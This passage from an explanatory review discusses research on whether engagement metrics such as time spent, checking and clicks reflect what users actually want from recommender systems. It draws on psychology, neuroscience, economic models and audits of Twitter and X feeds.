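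Brain scans provide similar evidence. *Biological principles for music and mental health* reports that dopamine activity surges in the nucleus accumbens, a reward area of the brain, when music gives people chills, and that the response there is stronger the more a person likes the music. But dopamine is probably not the only chemical involved. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans*, from 2026, cites recent evidence that opioid receptors also play a prominent part in the pleasure of music.

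Ferreri and colleagues suggest that dopamine may have a different or additional role in abstract activities. A song builds expectations and then meets or delays them, so much of its pleasure may lie in anticipation, which is harder to separate from "wanting" than the taste of sugar is. If so, wanting and liking may be less distinct for songs, films and stories than for food. That would be relevant to video services, which recommend things much more like music than like sugar water. But wanting and liking can rise together under one drug and still separate under other conditions, so the music experiment doesn't show that people always enjoy what draws them.

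### Urges, enjoyment and social media

Psychologists have looked for the split between wanting and liking in social media use, mostly with questionnaires. In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, Wadsley and Ihssen (2022) studied 411 people aged 18 to 30. They asked participants how many hours a day they spent on social media and how often they checked it. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about problematic use, which covered topics such as conflict and withdrawal.

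To measure reactions to cues, the researchers showed people the logos of the services they used, each with a red notification badge, and asked how much each logo made them want to check the service. They subtracted the same rating for other logos, such as an app store's, so that people who react strongly to everything wouldn't distort the result. They asked separately how much people enjoyed social media and how often they felt urges to use it.

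| | Hours per day | Frequency of checking | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to logos (correlation) | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Urges, with enjoyment held fixed | 0.156 | 0.389 | 0.380 |
| Enjoyment, with urges held fixed | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.088 |

The last two rows show how many standard deviations higher a person's use tends to be when her urges or her enjoyment are one standard deviation higher. Urges predicted frequent checking and problematic use much better than enjoyment did, but enjoyment predicted hours per day slightly better. People's reactions to the logos correlated with how often they checked, but almost not at all with how long they spent.

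Time spent was only weakly related to both urges and enjoyment, so the study doesn't support treating time as a measure of "liking", even if checking measures "wanting". The two coefficients for time, 0.171 and 0.156, are practically the same, because with 411 people each has a margin of error of about 0.1. Urges and enjoyment together explained about 7% of the variation in hours per day, compared with 19% for checking.

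Enjoyment by itself explained about 5% of the variation in hours, so hours are a very poor measure of how much someone says she enjoys social media compared with other people. This is a problem for adding up minutes across people, as in the comparison of Ana and Ben. It is less of a problem for ranking one person's feed, because she might still spend the most time on the posts she enjoys most. The study compared different people, so it didn't test this.

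The measures are also rough. People reported their own hours and checking, although the researchers encouraged them to look these up on their phones. Everyone answered between April and July 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted most people's routines. The study measured each person only once, so it can't show whether urges make people check more or frequent checking creates the urges.

An earlier, more preliminary study by the same pair, Ihssen and Wadsley (2021), also linked urges to checking and to problematic use. But it had no comparison logos, and its link between logo reactions and problematic use disappeared in the 2022 study, which included them. Enjoyment was also less strongly related to time spent in the 2021 study. The link between logos and checking has therefore been replicated, but the link between enjoyment and time spent still needs to be retested.

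Wadsley and Ihssen also tried to measure "wanting" without asking people about it. In a computer task, people pressed one key to move towards a logo and another to move away from it. On average, they moved towards social media logos in 666 milliseconds and towards other logos in 784. This suggests an automatic pull, though greater familiarity with the social media logos may explain some of the gap. People with a stronger pull checked social media slightly more often, but the pull explained less than 2% of the differences in checking and didn't predict hours of use or problematic use. Most young users seem to share it.

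The reasons people give for using social media also differ depending on whether use is measured by frequency of checking or by time spent. Wadsley, Covey and Ihssen (2021), in *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives*, analysed answers from the same 411 people. Frequent checking was associated with seeking social rewards, such as approval, and looking for enjoyable content. Long hours were associated with self-expression, recording life events and a desire for negative interactions such as trolling. People who checked often were therefore partly looking for enjoyment, not just acting on an urge, and long hours could reflect a wish to annoy others.

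#### Willpower as a measure of "wanting"

Asking people what they "want" can be misleading. A recovering alcoholic at a party may truthfully say that he doesn't want a drink and still need a great deal of willpower to refuse one. File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency*, therefore asked people to imagine a tempting situation and rate how much willpower they would need to resist, and how good or bad they would feel.

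Their survey of 749 adults covered four kinds of substance and ten behaviours, including social media, gaming, shopping and watching TV series. It asked in detail only about those that people thought they had overdone in the past year. When use was one standard deviation more intense, people reported needing 0.23 standard deviations more willpower beforehand and 0.48 more to abstain for a day afterwards, but they expected 0.09 less pleasure.

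This fits the theory, but the measure has a weakness. People may need more willpower to give up a frequent activity because they enjoy it, because their friends expect it or because they have nothing else to do that evening. The largest result is also the hardest to interpret, since only the question about abstaining afterwards specified a 24-hour period. Going a day without the activity is harder for someone who does it every day than for someone who does it once a week, as File and colleagues partly acknowledge.

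Differences in method may explain why these results differ from those of Wadsley and Ihssen, who found more enjoyment among people who spent longer on social media. File and colleagues defined intensity as how often people did something multiplied by how much they did each time, so their measure did not separate frequent checking from time spent. They also combined all 14 substances and behaviours, and left out uses that people were happy with. If someone watched two hours of cookery videos a day and thought that was about right, that viewing was not counted.

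A more basic problem is how to measure "wanting" and "liking" in humans. File and colleagues cite a review of 84 publications, which found no agreed method. A rat's lip-licking is hard to fake, but people can easily fake a smile. They may also mistake a stronger urge for greater pleasure.

### Forecasting viewing from brain scans

One alternative to self-report is to measure brain activity. Tong, Yavuz Acikalin and colleagues (2020), in *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market*, scanned people while they chose and watched videos in a task that imitated YouTube. They first tested whether brain activity predicted each person's decisions to start and stop watching. They then tested whether the group's average activity for each video forecast how often and how long other people watched it online.

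Brain activity during the first moments of a video was the most informative. More activity in the nucleus accumbens and less in the anterior insula, a region associated with unpleasant anticipation, forecast more views and longer viewing by strangers. Activity while people were still choosing a video did not forecast how long the public would watch. According to Stanford's account of the research, brain responses helped to forecast a video's popularity on the internet, but what participants said and did in the laboratory did not.

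This suggests that viewing time partly reflects a reaction that people have within seconds and may not be able to report. It is less clear whether that reaction is "wanting" or "liking". Tong and colleagues describe it as anticipatory, which sounds closer to "wanting", and the nucleus accumbens is part of the dopamine system studied in the animal experiments. But its activity also rises with how much people like a piece of music, so a scan of this region can't distinguish the two. The study also forecast engagement itself, and even a perfect forecast of viewing time would not show whether the viewing was worthwhile.

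Scans of people using a real recommender system are also hard to interpret. *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies*, on social media use, describes an experiment in which 30 TikTok users watched videos the app had recommended to them personally and videos it recommends to new users. The personal recommendations produced more activity in parts of the default mode network, a set of regions often active when people think about themselves or let their minds wander. We can't tell from this difference whether people enjoyed the personal recommendations more or just found it harder to stop watching them.

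### Opening, staying and coming back

Different kinds of engagement may depend on "wanting" and "liking" to different degrees. Cue-triggered "wanting" should matter most when a person opens an app or clicks on a video, because she has only a badge, title or picture to go on. Once she is watching, boredom or pleasure can also affect how long she stays. This would explain why reactions to logos were associated with checking but not with hours spent. It remains a hypothesis, because nobody has measured both processes at the click and during the viewing that follows. Starting and continuing to watch are also harder to separate in a feed, which offers a new cue every few seconds. The section "When people stay longer than they wish" covers economists' models of impulsive continuation.

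Suppose a woman opens an app 30 times on Monday for a minute each time, and on Tuesday opens it once and watches a 30-minute documentary. She spends the same total time on the app both days. If the number of visits depends more on urges than viewing time does, a company that rewards visits will favour Monday's pattern, and will have more reason to send her notifications than to find her another documentary.

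This casts some doubt on retention as a measure of active choice, which is how Cunningham and colleagues treat it in their workshop paper. Returning to a service is more like checking than watching, and checking was the behaviour most clearly associated with urges. Coming back the next day is a much weaker sign of an urge than looking at the phone every half-hour, and people also return to services they enjoy, so a rise in retention could reflect urges or enjoyment.

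A platform could investigate this by hiding the badges for randomly chosen users, counting their visits, and asking both groups how much they enjoyed each visit and whether they were glad of it afterwards, as in the surveys in "What users say when they are asked". If the visits that disappeared were mostly ones that people would have rated poorly, the average rating of the remaining visits should rise. If the rating stayed the same, the badges had probably been prompting visits that people enjoyed as much as their other visits.

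## When people stay longer than they wish

Once someone has opened an app, a run of videos may keep them watching longer than they would like. Economists can model this by assuming only that people sometimes act on impulses they would overrule if they thought ahead, without settling how "wanting" works in the brain.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. The platform in their model aims only to make its users happy, but it can't observe their happiness, so it judges it by how long they stay.

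### An impulsive self and a forward-looking self

In the model, a user watches items one after another, and two "selves" share control over when she stops. If the item she has just seen appeals to the impulsive self, she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the forward-looking self decides. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self while she is still interested.
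- *W*, the outside option, is what she could have gained by doing something else instead of watching one item.
- *q*, the span, is the probability after each item that she still wants more.
- *p*, the moreishness, is the probability that an item makes her continue on impulse.

Her session has two parts. In the first, she is still interested. She watches one item, wants a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on. The expected number of items in this part is therefore 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*). Each item gives her a net benefit of *v* − *W*.

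In the second part she has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to her. But she can leave only when an item fails to trigger the impulse to continue. The last item she wanted leads to an unwanted one with probability *p*, which leads to another with probability *p*, so the expected number of unwanted items is *p* + *p*² + … = *p*/(1 − *p*). Each costs her *W*. Adding the two parts gives

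expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The forward-looking self anticipates all this when deciding whether to open the app. If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open it, and the session length is zero.

Suppose *W* is 1 and *v* is 3, and compare three feeds:

| Feed | Span *q* | Moreishness *p* | Items watched | Benefit |
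|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Better content | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish content | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |

Both new feeds double the session length. The better content also doubles the user's benefit. With the moreish content, she gains 2 from each of the five items she wanted and loses 1 on each of the five she didn't, so her benefit falls by half. A platform that records only session lengths can't tell these two changes apart.

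### Longer sessions until the user quits

Suppose the engineers keep the span at 0.8 and make the feed more moreish in small steps, keeping each change that lengthens sessions. At *p* = 0.5 the user watches 6 items and her benefit is 9. At 0.75 she watches 8 items for a benefit of 7, and at 0.9 she watches 14 for a benefit of 1. At 10/11 she watches 15 items and her benefit is zero. If *p* rises any further, she stops using the feed.

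With these numbers, every unwanted item makes the session one item longer and reduces the benefit by one. Sessions are therefore longest exactly when the user has no benefit left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds for any values of *q*, *v* and *W*, provided that the feed was worth visiting to begin with and only moreishness changes. The company's experiments would appear successful, with longer and longer sessions, until the user stopped visiting.

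In practice, users wouldn't all quit at once, because their outside options differ. If *W* is 1.5, the five wanted items give a total benefit of 7.5 and each unwanted one subtracts 1.5, so the user leaves once she expects more than five unwanted items. The nurse who gives up sleep to watch videos would quit before the retired man with an empty afternoon. The average session length among the remaining users could keep rising while the people with the best alternatives left. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest looking at how many people visit as well as how long they stay.

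This is an argument for using retention, since in the model only the forward-looking self decides whether to open the app. But some visits begin without such a decision. The researchers give the example that a video shared by a friend through another service can draw someone in before her forward-looking self can refuse. A notification badge may have a similar effect.

### When engagement and benefit rise together

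A more gripping video may also be a better one, so moreishness doesn't always harm the user. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, with *v* = 3 + *p*, and the span stays at 0.8. The user's benefit then rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5 at *p* = 0.55, when she watches about six items. Up to that point, she benefits more as her sessions get longer. But a company that maximised session length would raise *p* to 0.94, where she watches nearly 20 items and gains nothing.

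Engagement can also mislead when viewers don't act impulsively. Suppose a man wants to fix a dripping tap, and the platform replaces a few good videos with a long series that teaches the same repair more slowly. If the span rises from 0.8 to 0.9 but the value per video falls from 3 to 1.5, he watches 10 videos instead of 5 and his benefit falls from 10 to 5. He wanted to watch each one because he still hadn't learned how to fix the tap.

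Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the feed with the longest sessions isn't the best one for the user, it either is more moreish than the best feed or has a longer span and a lower value per item.

Maximising session length therefore works well if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose, for example, that *p* is never above 0.1, *v* is always within 0.1 of 3, and the best feed keeps the user for five items. Choosing the feed with the longest sessions then reduces her benefit by at most about 1.3 out of about 10. Whether a real platform meets these conditions depends on its content and can't be determined from session lengths alone.

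A service can experiment by inserting breaks into the feed. A user who is still interested will probably continue, while one who was watching on impulse has a chance to leave. If users often leave right after a break, that would suggest the content is moreish.

The model rests on some strong assumptions: that items resemble one another, that the user knows how much she can expect to gain from a visit, and that her interest ends suddenly. The researchers show, though, that a gradual decline in interest leads to similar behaviour. More importantly, we can't learn from the model how large *p* is on any actual service.

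### How much of social media use people would rather avoid

Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, who had worked on the Facebook deactivation experiment, later joined Lena Song to measure how much longer people stay on apps than they wish. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), they analysed data from 1,933 American adults who installed an app that recorded their phone use between spring and summer 2020. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on the apps the study covered, which were Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

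The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, and some people received both:

- *A bonus.* For three weeks, people earned $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the next two three-week periods, without any payment, they still used the apps for 19 and then 12 minutes a day less than the control group.
- *Limits.* People could set a daily time limit for each app, and any change took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to do so, but 78% still had limits strict enough to matter in the last weeks of the study. Use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

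The lasting effect of the bonus suggests that social media use is habit-forming, because temporarily using it less made people use it less later. The limits suggest a problem with self-control, since someone who always stopped when she wished would have no use for them. People were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. They also slightly underestimated their future use. The control group used the apps for about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. This matters for the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, because people who underestimate how long they will stay may keep visiting after the benefit has become negative.

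#### Where the figure of 31% comes from

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, nearly twice the 16% reduction that the limits produced.

The first step is to measure temptation in dollars. A price of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, so a price of about $2.68 an hour would reduce it by a full hour. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. A price of 2.68 × 24.3/60 = $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect, so temptation works like a subsidy of $1.09 for every hour on the apps.

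The second step accounts for habit. From how the bonus effect faded, the researchers estimate that an extra minute of daily use in one three-week period adds 0.34 minutes in the next and 0.10 in the one after, for a total of about 0.49 minutes over all later periods. Removing temptation would therefore reduce use directly, and then further as the habit weakened. The total reduction would eventually reach 24.3/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes, which is 31% of 153 minutes.

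The experiment supports the first step better than the second. If weaker habits reduced use as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. The researchers suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded. Other choices probably make the estimate too low, such as assuming that the limits removed all temptation, although many people could postpone a limit when they reached it. Most of the alternative calculations gave higher figures, as did weighting the sample to resemble American adults.

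In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief revisiting the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out that platforms have changed considerably since 2020, especially through the growth of short videos. The 31% figure is therefore an estimate for an older kind of social media, among people who volunteered for a study and received step-by-step help with setting limits.

#### Overuse differs between people and apps

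The brief estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day to social media use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Two people who both spend two hours a day on an app may therefore differ greatly in how much of that time they would have chosen in advance. If everyone instead overused social media by 31%, a company could discount all viewing time by the same amount, and comparisons between users would stay the same.

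How much people want to change their use also varies by app. When the researchers asked about ideal use, the average participant wanted to spend 22% less time on Facebook. On average, participants were content with their use of email, news and maps, and wanted slightly more time with music and podcasts. An hour on Facebook is therefore weaker evidence of a considered preference than an hour of podcasts.

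#### A lot of time but a small loss

Overuse costs people less than the amount of time might suggest. The first unwanted minute is almost worth having, and the last falls short by the full $1.09 an hour, so the average shortfall is about half that. Over 24.3 minutes a day, the loss is about $0.22, or $4.62 in three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would give up to have the limits. Allcott and colleagues warn that this isn't a full account of welfare, because they couldn't measure how past use affects later enjoyment.

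People don't feel strongly about these minutes, so a payment of only $2.50 an hour was enough to cut use by 39%.

Overuse also doesn't mean that people would be better off without the service. Allcott and colleagues put the total loss in the United States at about $20 billion a year, but cite estimates that individual platforms provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus. The user with the moreish feed didn't want half of what she watched, but she still had a benefit of 5.

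### Choosing for tonight and choosing for next week

People can also want to watch something different from what they chose earlier. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, studied this with data from Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-post rental company. Customers kept a ranked list of films to receive, could have three at home at a time, and paid no late fees. They listed films to watch in the future, then chose which of the three at home to watch when they were ready to watch one.

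The researchers had volunteers rate 500 films on how much people feel they should watch each one and how much they feel like watching it. They used these ratings to estimate scores for the rest of the catalogue, then examined 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers over four months in 2006.

Customers kept highbrow films longer before returning them. The same person would be expected to keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Customers sometimes rented one film before another but returned it after. This happened in 13.3% of cases when the film rented first was the more highbrow, and in 11.3% when it was the less highbrow.

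These effects are small. In separate analyses of individual customers, only 55% kept highbrow films longer, and about half would do so by chance. But the study is useful because both choices are real behaviour, and they suggest different preferences. We can't use revealed preference to decide which is right, because either choice would count as evidence of what the person prefers.

The study also shows that time can be a misleading measure of preference. If Quickflix had treated the number of days customers kept a film as a sign of interest, it would have concluded that they especially loved the documentaries they were putting off.

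### Algorithms trained on fast choices

Many recommender systems learn mainly from quick decisions. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the underlying mistake as predicting clicks while hoping to identify preferences. If people choose differently when they hurry, a system that predicts their hurried choices perfectly will reproduce any errors in those choices.

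Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this in the case of prejudice. In a laboratory experiment, people chose between films that strangers had recommended. The researchers randomly varied the strangers' names to suggest that they belonged to the participant's own group or another, and rushed some participants. People favoured recommendations from their own group, especially when rushed. An algorithm trained on the rushed choices was also more biased than one trained on the unhurried choices.

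The researchers then examined two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts and learns largely from scrolling, which users described as fairly automatic. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from decisions users said they made more deliberately. Participants rated how much they wanted to see each post. Among posts they wanted equally, News Feed ranked those by friends of their own race higher. On average, posts by own-race friends in the least-wanted quarter ranked nearly as high as posts by friends of other races in the next quarter up. The researchers found no detectable bias in People You May Know. They saw the same pattern in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

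The Facebook results are weaker evidence than the laboratory experiment because the two algorithms differ in many ways besides how quickly people make the choices each is based on. Participants may also have hidden their prejudice when they rated posts. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and that a wish to look unprejudiced should have affected the ratings of suggested friends just as much.

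A ranking can make a slight bias much more visible. Suppose a woman clicks on 10% of posts by friends in her own group and 9% of otherwise identical posts by other friends. Someone watching her for an evening wouldn't notice the difference. But if the system predicts those rates correctly and sorts by them, it puts every post by friends in her group above every post by the others.

Adding more deliberate signals to the training data may not solve the problem. Lerman argues that systems that aim for accurate predictions will tend to favour fast reactions, because these are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements. She offers no new data, but her argument fits the earlier analysis of ranking weights, in which a system does better to rely on signals it can predict with little error. A designer who relies on such signals could end up giving more weight to impulse.

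### Which self should count

All this research treats considered choices as the standard from which impulsive ones depart, and the researchers know this is an assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a person could be said to have two inconsistent sets of preferences, and they choose to treat those of the forward-looking self as the actual ones. Agan and colleagues call considered choices "preferences" for convenience and accept that nobody can know for certain what a person truly prefers.

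One can object that the preferences people form on reflection have no special authority over their choices in the moment. Suppose that on Sunday a man plans to watch a documentary about the First World War on Wednesday, but on Wednesday he comes home after eleven hours at work and watches a comedy instead. When he made the plan, he didn't know how tired he would be, and it was easy to be ambitious because he didn't have to watch the documentary yet. People may undervalue rest and fun when they reflect, partly because learning some history is easier to justify than laughing for an hour. A feed built on considered choices could then offer users less rest and fun than would be good for them.

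In the two-self model, the strength of this objection depends on how much each unwanted item is worth. The moreish feed gave a benefit of only 5 because the model assigns no value to the five unwanted items. If the impulsive self's enjoyment makes each of them worth 0.5, the benefit is 7.5. If each is worth 1, the benefit is 10, the same as for the original short session, and if each is worth more than 1, the longer session is better. We can't determine the correct value from session lengths.

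A defender of the forward-looking self can reply that it can approve of fun. The items it values at 3 may all be comedies, and it may simply want to stop after five of them. Many people are also content with their leisure when they think about it. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. This reply is convincing for disputes about when to stop, but less so for the film rentals, where the two choices favoured different kinds of film.

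Evidence also comes from people who restricted their own use and lived with the result. Their willingness to pay for limits proves little by itself, since it shows what they want when they stop to think about it. The low opt-out rate is better evidence, because anyone could opt out of the limits permanently and only about 4% did. If people had badly underestimated the rest and fun they would lose, more of them should have opted out.

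The bonus group's well-being weakly supports the same conclusion. After three weeks of using the apps nearly an hour less per day, these people scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an overall measure of it, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly, so they apparently lost little enjoyment by cutting back.

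Milkman and colleagues also argue that putting off highbrow films wasn't sensible, because customers kept them for less extra time as they gained experience with renting. But the customers may have learned to stop ordering documentaries they never felt like watching, in which case they were correcting their plans to fit what they chose in the evenings.

The case for following people's considered choices over their impulses is strongest for decisions about how long to stay. People thinking ahead can weigh another video against an hour's sleep, but when they act on impulse they respond only to what is on the screen. The case is weaker when people have to predict what they will enjoy when tired. Prejudice raises a separate problem, because the friends whose posts are ranked lower lose out whether we treat the user's considered or impulsive preferences as the real ones.

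The best time to ask the man who watched the comedy may be Thursday morning. By then he knows how tired he was and whether he enjoyed himself, though he doesn't know how he would have felt after the documentary.

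## What users say when they are asked

Researchers have asked people about single posts, about news articles before and after reading them, and about whether they would prefer a whole platform not to exist. The answers often differ from the preferences inferred from engagement.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people the tweets they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The extension covered the page while it worked, so nobody saw the tweets in advance. The researchers then mixed the two sets in random order and asked users,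 for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Some people took part up to four times, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

The chronological feed is a useful comparison because it depends on whom people chose to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry tweets there too, so any extra anger in the ranked feed comes from the ranking.

The supplement to the preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) contains the full breakdown of answers:

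| "Do you want tweets like this?" | All tweets, chronological | All tweets, Twitter's ranking | Political tweets, chronological | Political tweets, Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 62.6% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| No | 13.4% | 13.3% | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Counting "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, people rated the tweets from Twitter's ranking about 0.02 points higher overall (0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political tweets about 0.07 points lower (0.18 standard deviations). Both differences are small. The standard deviation, about 0.36 points, measures the spread between users' average ratings. The two feeds contained about the same number of political tweets, so the overall gain must have come from the non-political ones.

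The same ranking had a clearer effect on behaviour. In Twitter's A/B tests, people spent more time on the platform with it than with a chronological feed. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* describes a separate 2023 experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement. If engagement and stated preference measured the same thing, users should have wanted the algorithm's political tweets at least as much as those in the chronological feed.

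The algorithm's tweets also made people angrier. On a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), readers' average anger rose from 0.31 to 0.41, or 0.27 standard deviations. For political tweets it rose from 1.04 to 1.19, and readers thought that the people who wrote those tweets were much angrier too, by 0.75 standard deviations. Readers also felt sadder and more anxious, though slightly happier. Milli and colleagues had predicted that they would feel happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings for retention and pleasant feelings should bring people back. The tweets also gave readers a worse opinion of their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and a slightly better one of their own side.

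People may have disliked the political tweets partly because the algorithm showed many of them more from the other political side, and not only because the tweets were hostile. About three-quarters of the participants leaned left, and for them the share of political tweets that leaned right doubled, from 8% to 16%. Some of the extra "no" answers may therefore have meant "I don't want to hear from these people", which is a real preference, but not one every designer would want to satisfy.

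The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they had to consider every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past. Milli and colleagues got similar results when they looked at only the first five tweets in each feed, and when a language model, rather than the participants, judged the tweets' anger and hostility.

### A feed built from the answers

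Milli and colleagues then used the ratings to build a new feed for each person. They took all the tweets the person had rated, sorted them by rating, broke ties at random and kept the top ten. They also tried a version that subtracted half a point from the rating of any tweet hostile to a political group. Half a point is less than the gap between adjacent answers, so the penalty only changed the order of tweets the person had rated equally.

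| Average for each feed | Chronological | Twitter's ranking | Ranked by answers | Ranked by answers, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's rating (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Tweets hostile to a political group | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |

The ratings in the last two columns are high because the researchers picked the tweets that people had already said they wanted. A platform would have to predict those answers for tweets nobody had rated, so its ratings would be lower.

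The feed built from users' answers made people happier and less angry than Twitter's ranking did, and it was less partisan. The drawback was that nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, at 34% of political tweets under Twitter's ranking and 33% in the feed built from answers. That feed also didn't significantly improve readers' opinions of their opponents.

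This differs from what Agan and colleagues found on Facebook, where people's stated wishes favoured their own race or religion less than the ranking did. Racial prejudice may be partly a reflex that people disown when they stop to think, but many people seem content with their dislike of the other party even on reflection. So we can't assume that more deliberate answers are more tolerant.

The answers also deserve little credit for the drop in anger relative to Twitter's ranking, most of which came from mixing in chronological tweets. If half of the tweets had been picked at random, readers' anger would have averaged about 0.36 and about 10% of the tweets would have been hostile, close to the 0.35 and 9.3% obtained by using the answers. Happiness would have been about 0.99 instead of 1.25. When people say which tweets they want, they apparently choose ones that please them but do little to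 avoid ones that anger them.

A "yes" also shows little about how strongly a person wants a tweet. About two of the ten tweets in each feed appeared in both, so each person rated around 18 different tweets and, on average, said "yes" to about 11. A feed held only ten, so chance often decided which of the wanted tweets a person got. This is also why the penalty could nearly halve the hostility without lowering the ratings. The researchers could replace hostile tweets with others that got the same answer, but a person who loved a dropped tweet and only mildly liked its replacement had no way to tell them.

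The pool of tweets was small, and about half of it came from Twitter's ranking. People might welcome polite tweets from the other side if a platform showed them some.

### Personal values and what X promotes

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared what people say they value in life with what X (formerly Twitter) chose to show them. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 active American users, a sample that matched the population on ethnicity, gender and party.

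To describe values, the researchers used a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which has 19 of them, such as tradition, caring, achievement and independent thought. The study has three parts:

1. *What people value.* Participants filled in a "values inventory" based on Schwartz's scheme, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*.
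2. *What posts express.* A language model, trained on human judgements, scored each post for all 19 values.
3. *What X promotes.* A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed and the posts from the accounts she follows. The researchers then estimated whether expressing a given value made a post from a followed account more or less likely to reach the "For You" feed.

They then correlated each person's ranking of the 19 values with the other rankings. A correlation of 1 means that X promotes values in exactly the order the person ranks them, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation.

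People's values correlated positively with the posts of the accounts they followed (0.30 on average) and negatively with the values X promoted (−0.15). X gave the largest boosts to posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, and it demoted posts about caring and dependability.

| Personal values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
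| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a replication, the figure for content that X promoted was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The negative result for Democrats is therefore fairly secure, while the result for Republicans is close to zero and could be positive or negative.

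#### How reliable the value scores are

The scores for posts are rough. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), the study that developed the method, collected judgements of 5,211 posts from 1,079 people. Two people who rated the same post agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20. A language model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.17 without special training, 0.29 after training on posts that people agreed about, and 0.33 with 25 extra questions to learn how each person sees values. These figures understate the agreement somewhat, because most posts express few values, so a tiny difference can reorder the whole list.

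Random errors in the scores would pull the correlations towards zero, so they are unlikely to have produced a negative one. Systematic error is a bigger concern. For 8 of the 19 values, people who held a value more strongly were also more likely to see it in posts. If the personalised model learned this tendency, it may have overestimated how well the accounts people follow match their values.

#### Replies as a possible cause

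Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain why a system that learns from behaviour would promote values its users don't hold. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts in order to argue. X gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like, so a few arguments could outweigh many likes. A woman who tells a stranger that he is wrong about immigration would then get more posts like his, and if she replied to some of those, the system would count her replies as further evidence that she wants such posts.

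This is plausible, but the researchers say it still needs a causal test. Nobody randomly varied what people replied to or how much weight X gave their replies. The extension also logged replies in the 24 hours after it had collected people's feeds, so these replies can't have shaped those feeds. There is also little evidence about replies. The logs contained 961 likes, reposts and replies with value scores, from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, or only about 65 replies.

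Other explanations are possible. Posts that got a lot of engagement across X tended to fit Republicans' values better than Democrats'. If X promotes widely popular posts, a Democrat could see such posts without ever replying to one.

The researchers apparently estimated one list of the values X promotes for all users and compared each person's values with that list. If so, the negative correlation shows that X tends to promote values its users rank low on average, but not that it selects posts that clash with a particular user's values in response to that user's behavior. Democrats could score lower than Republicans because they care less about tradition, even if X treated everyone identically.

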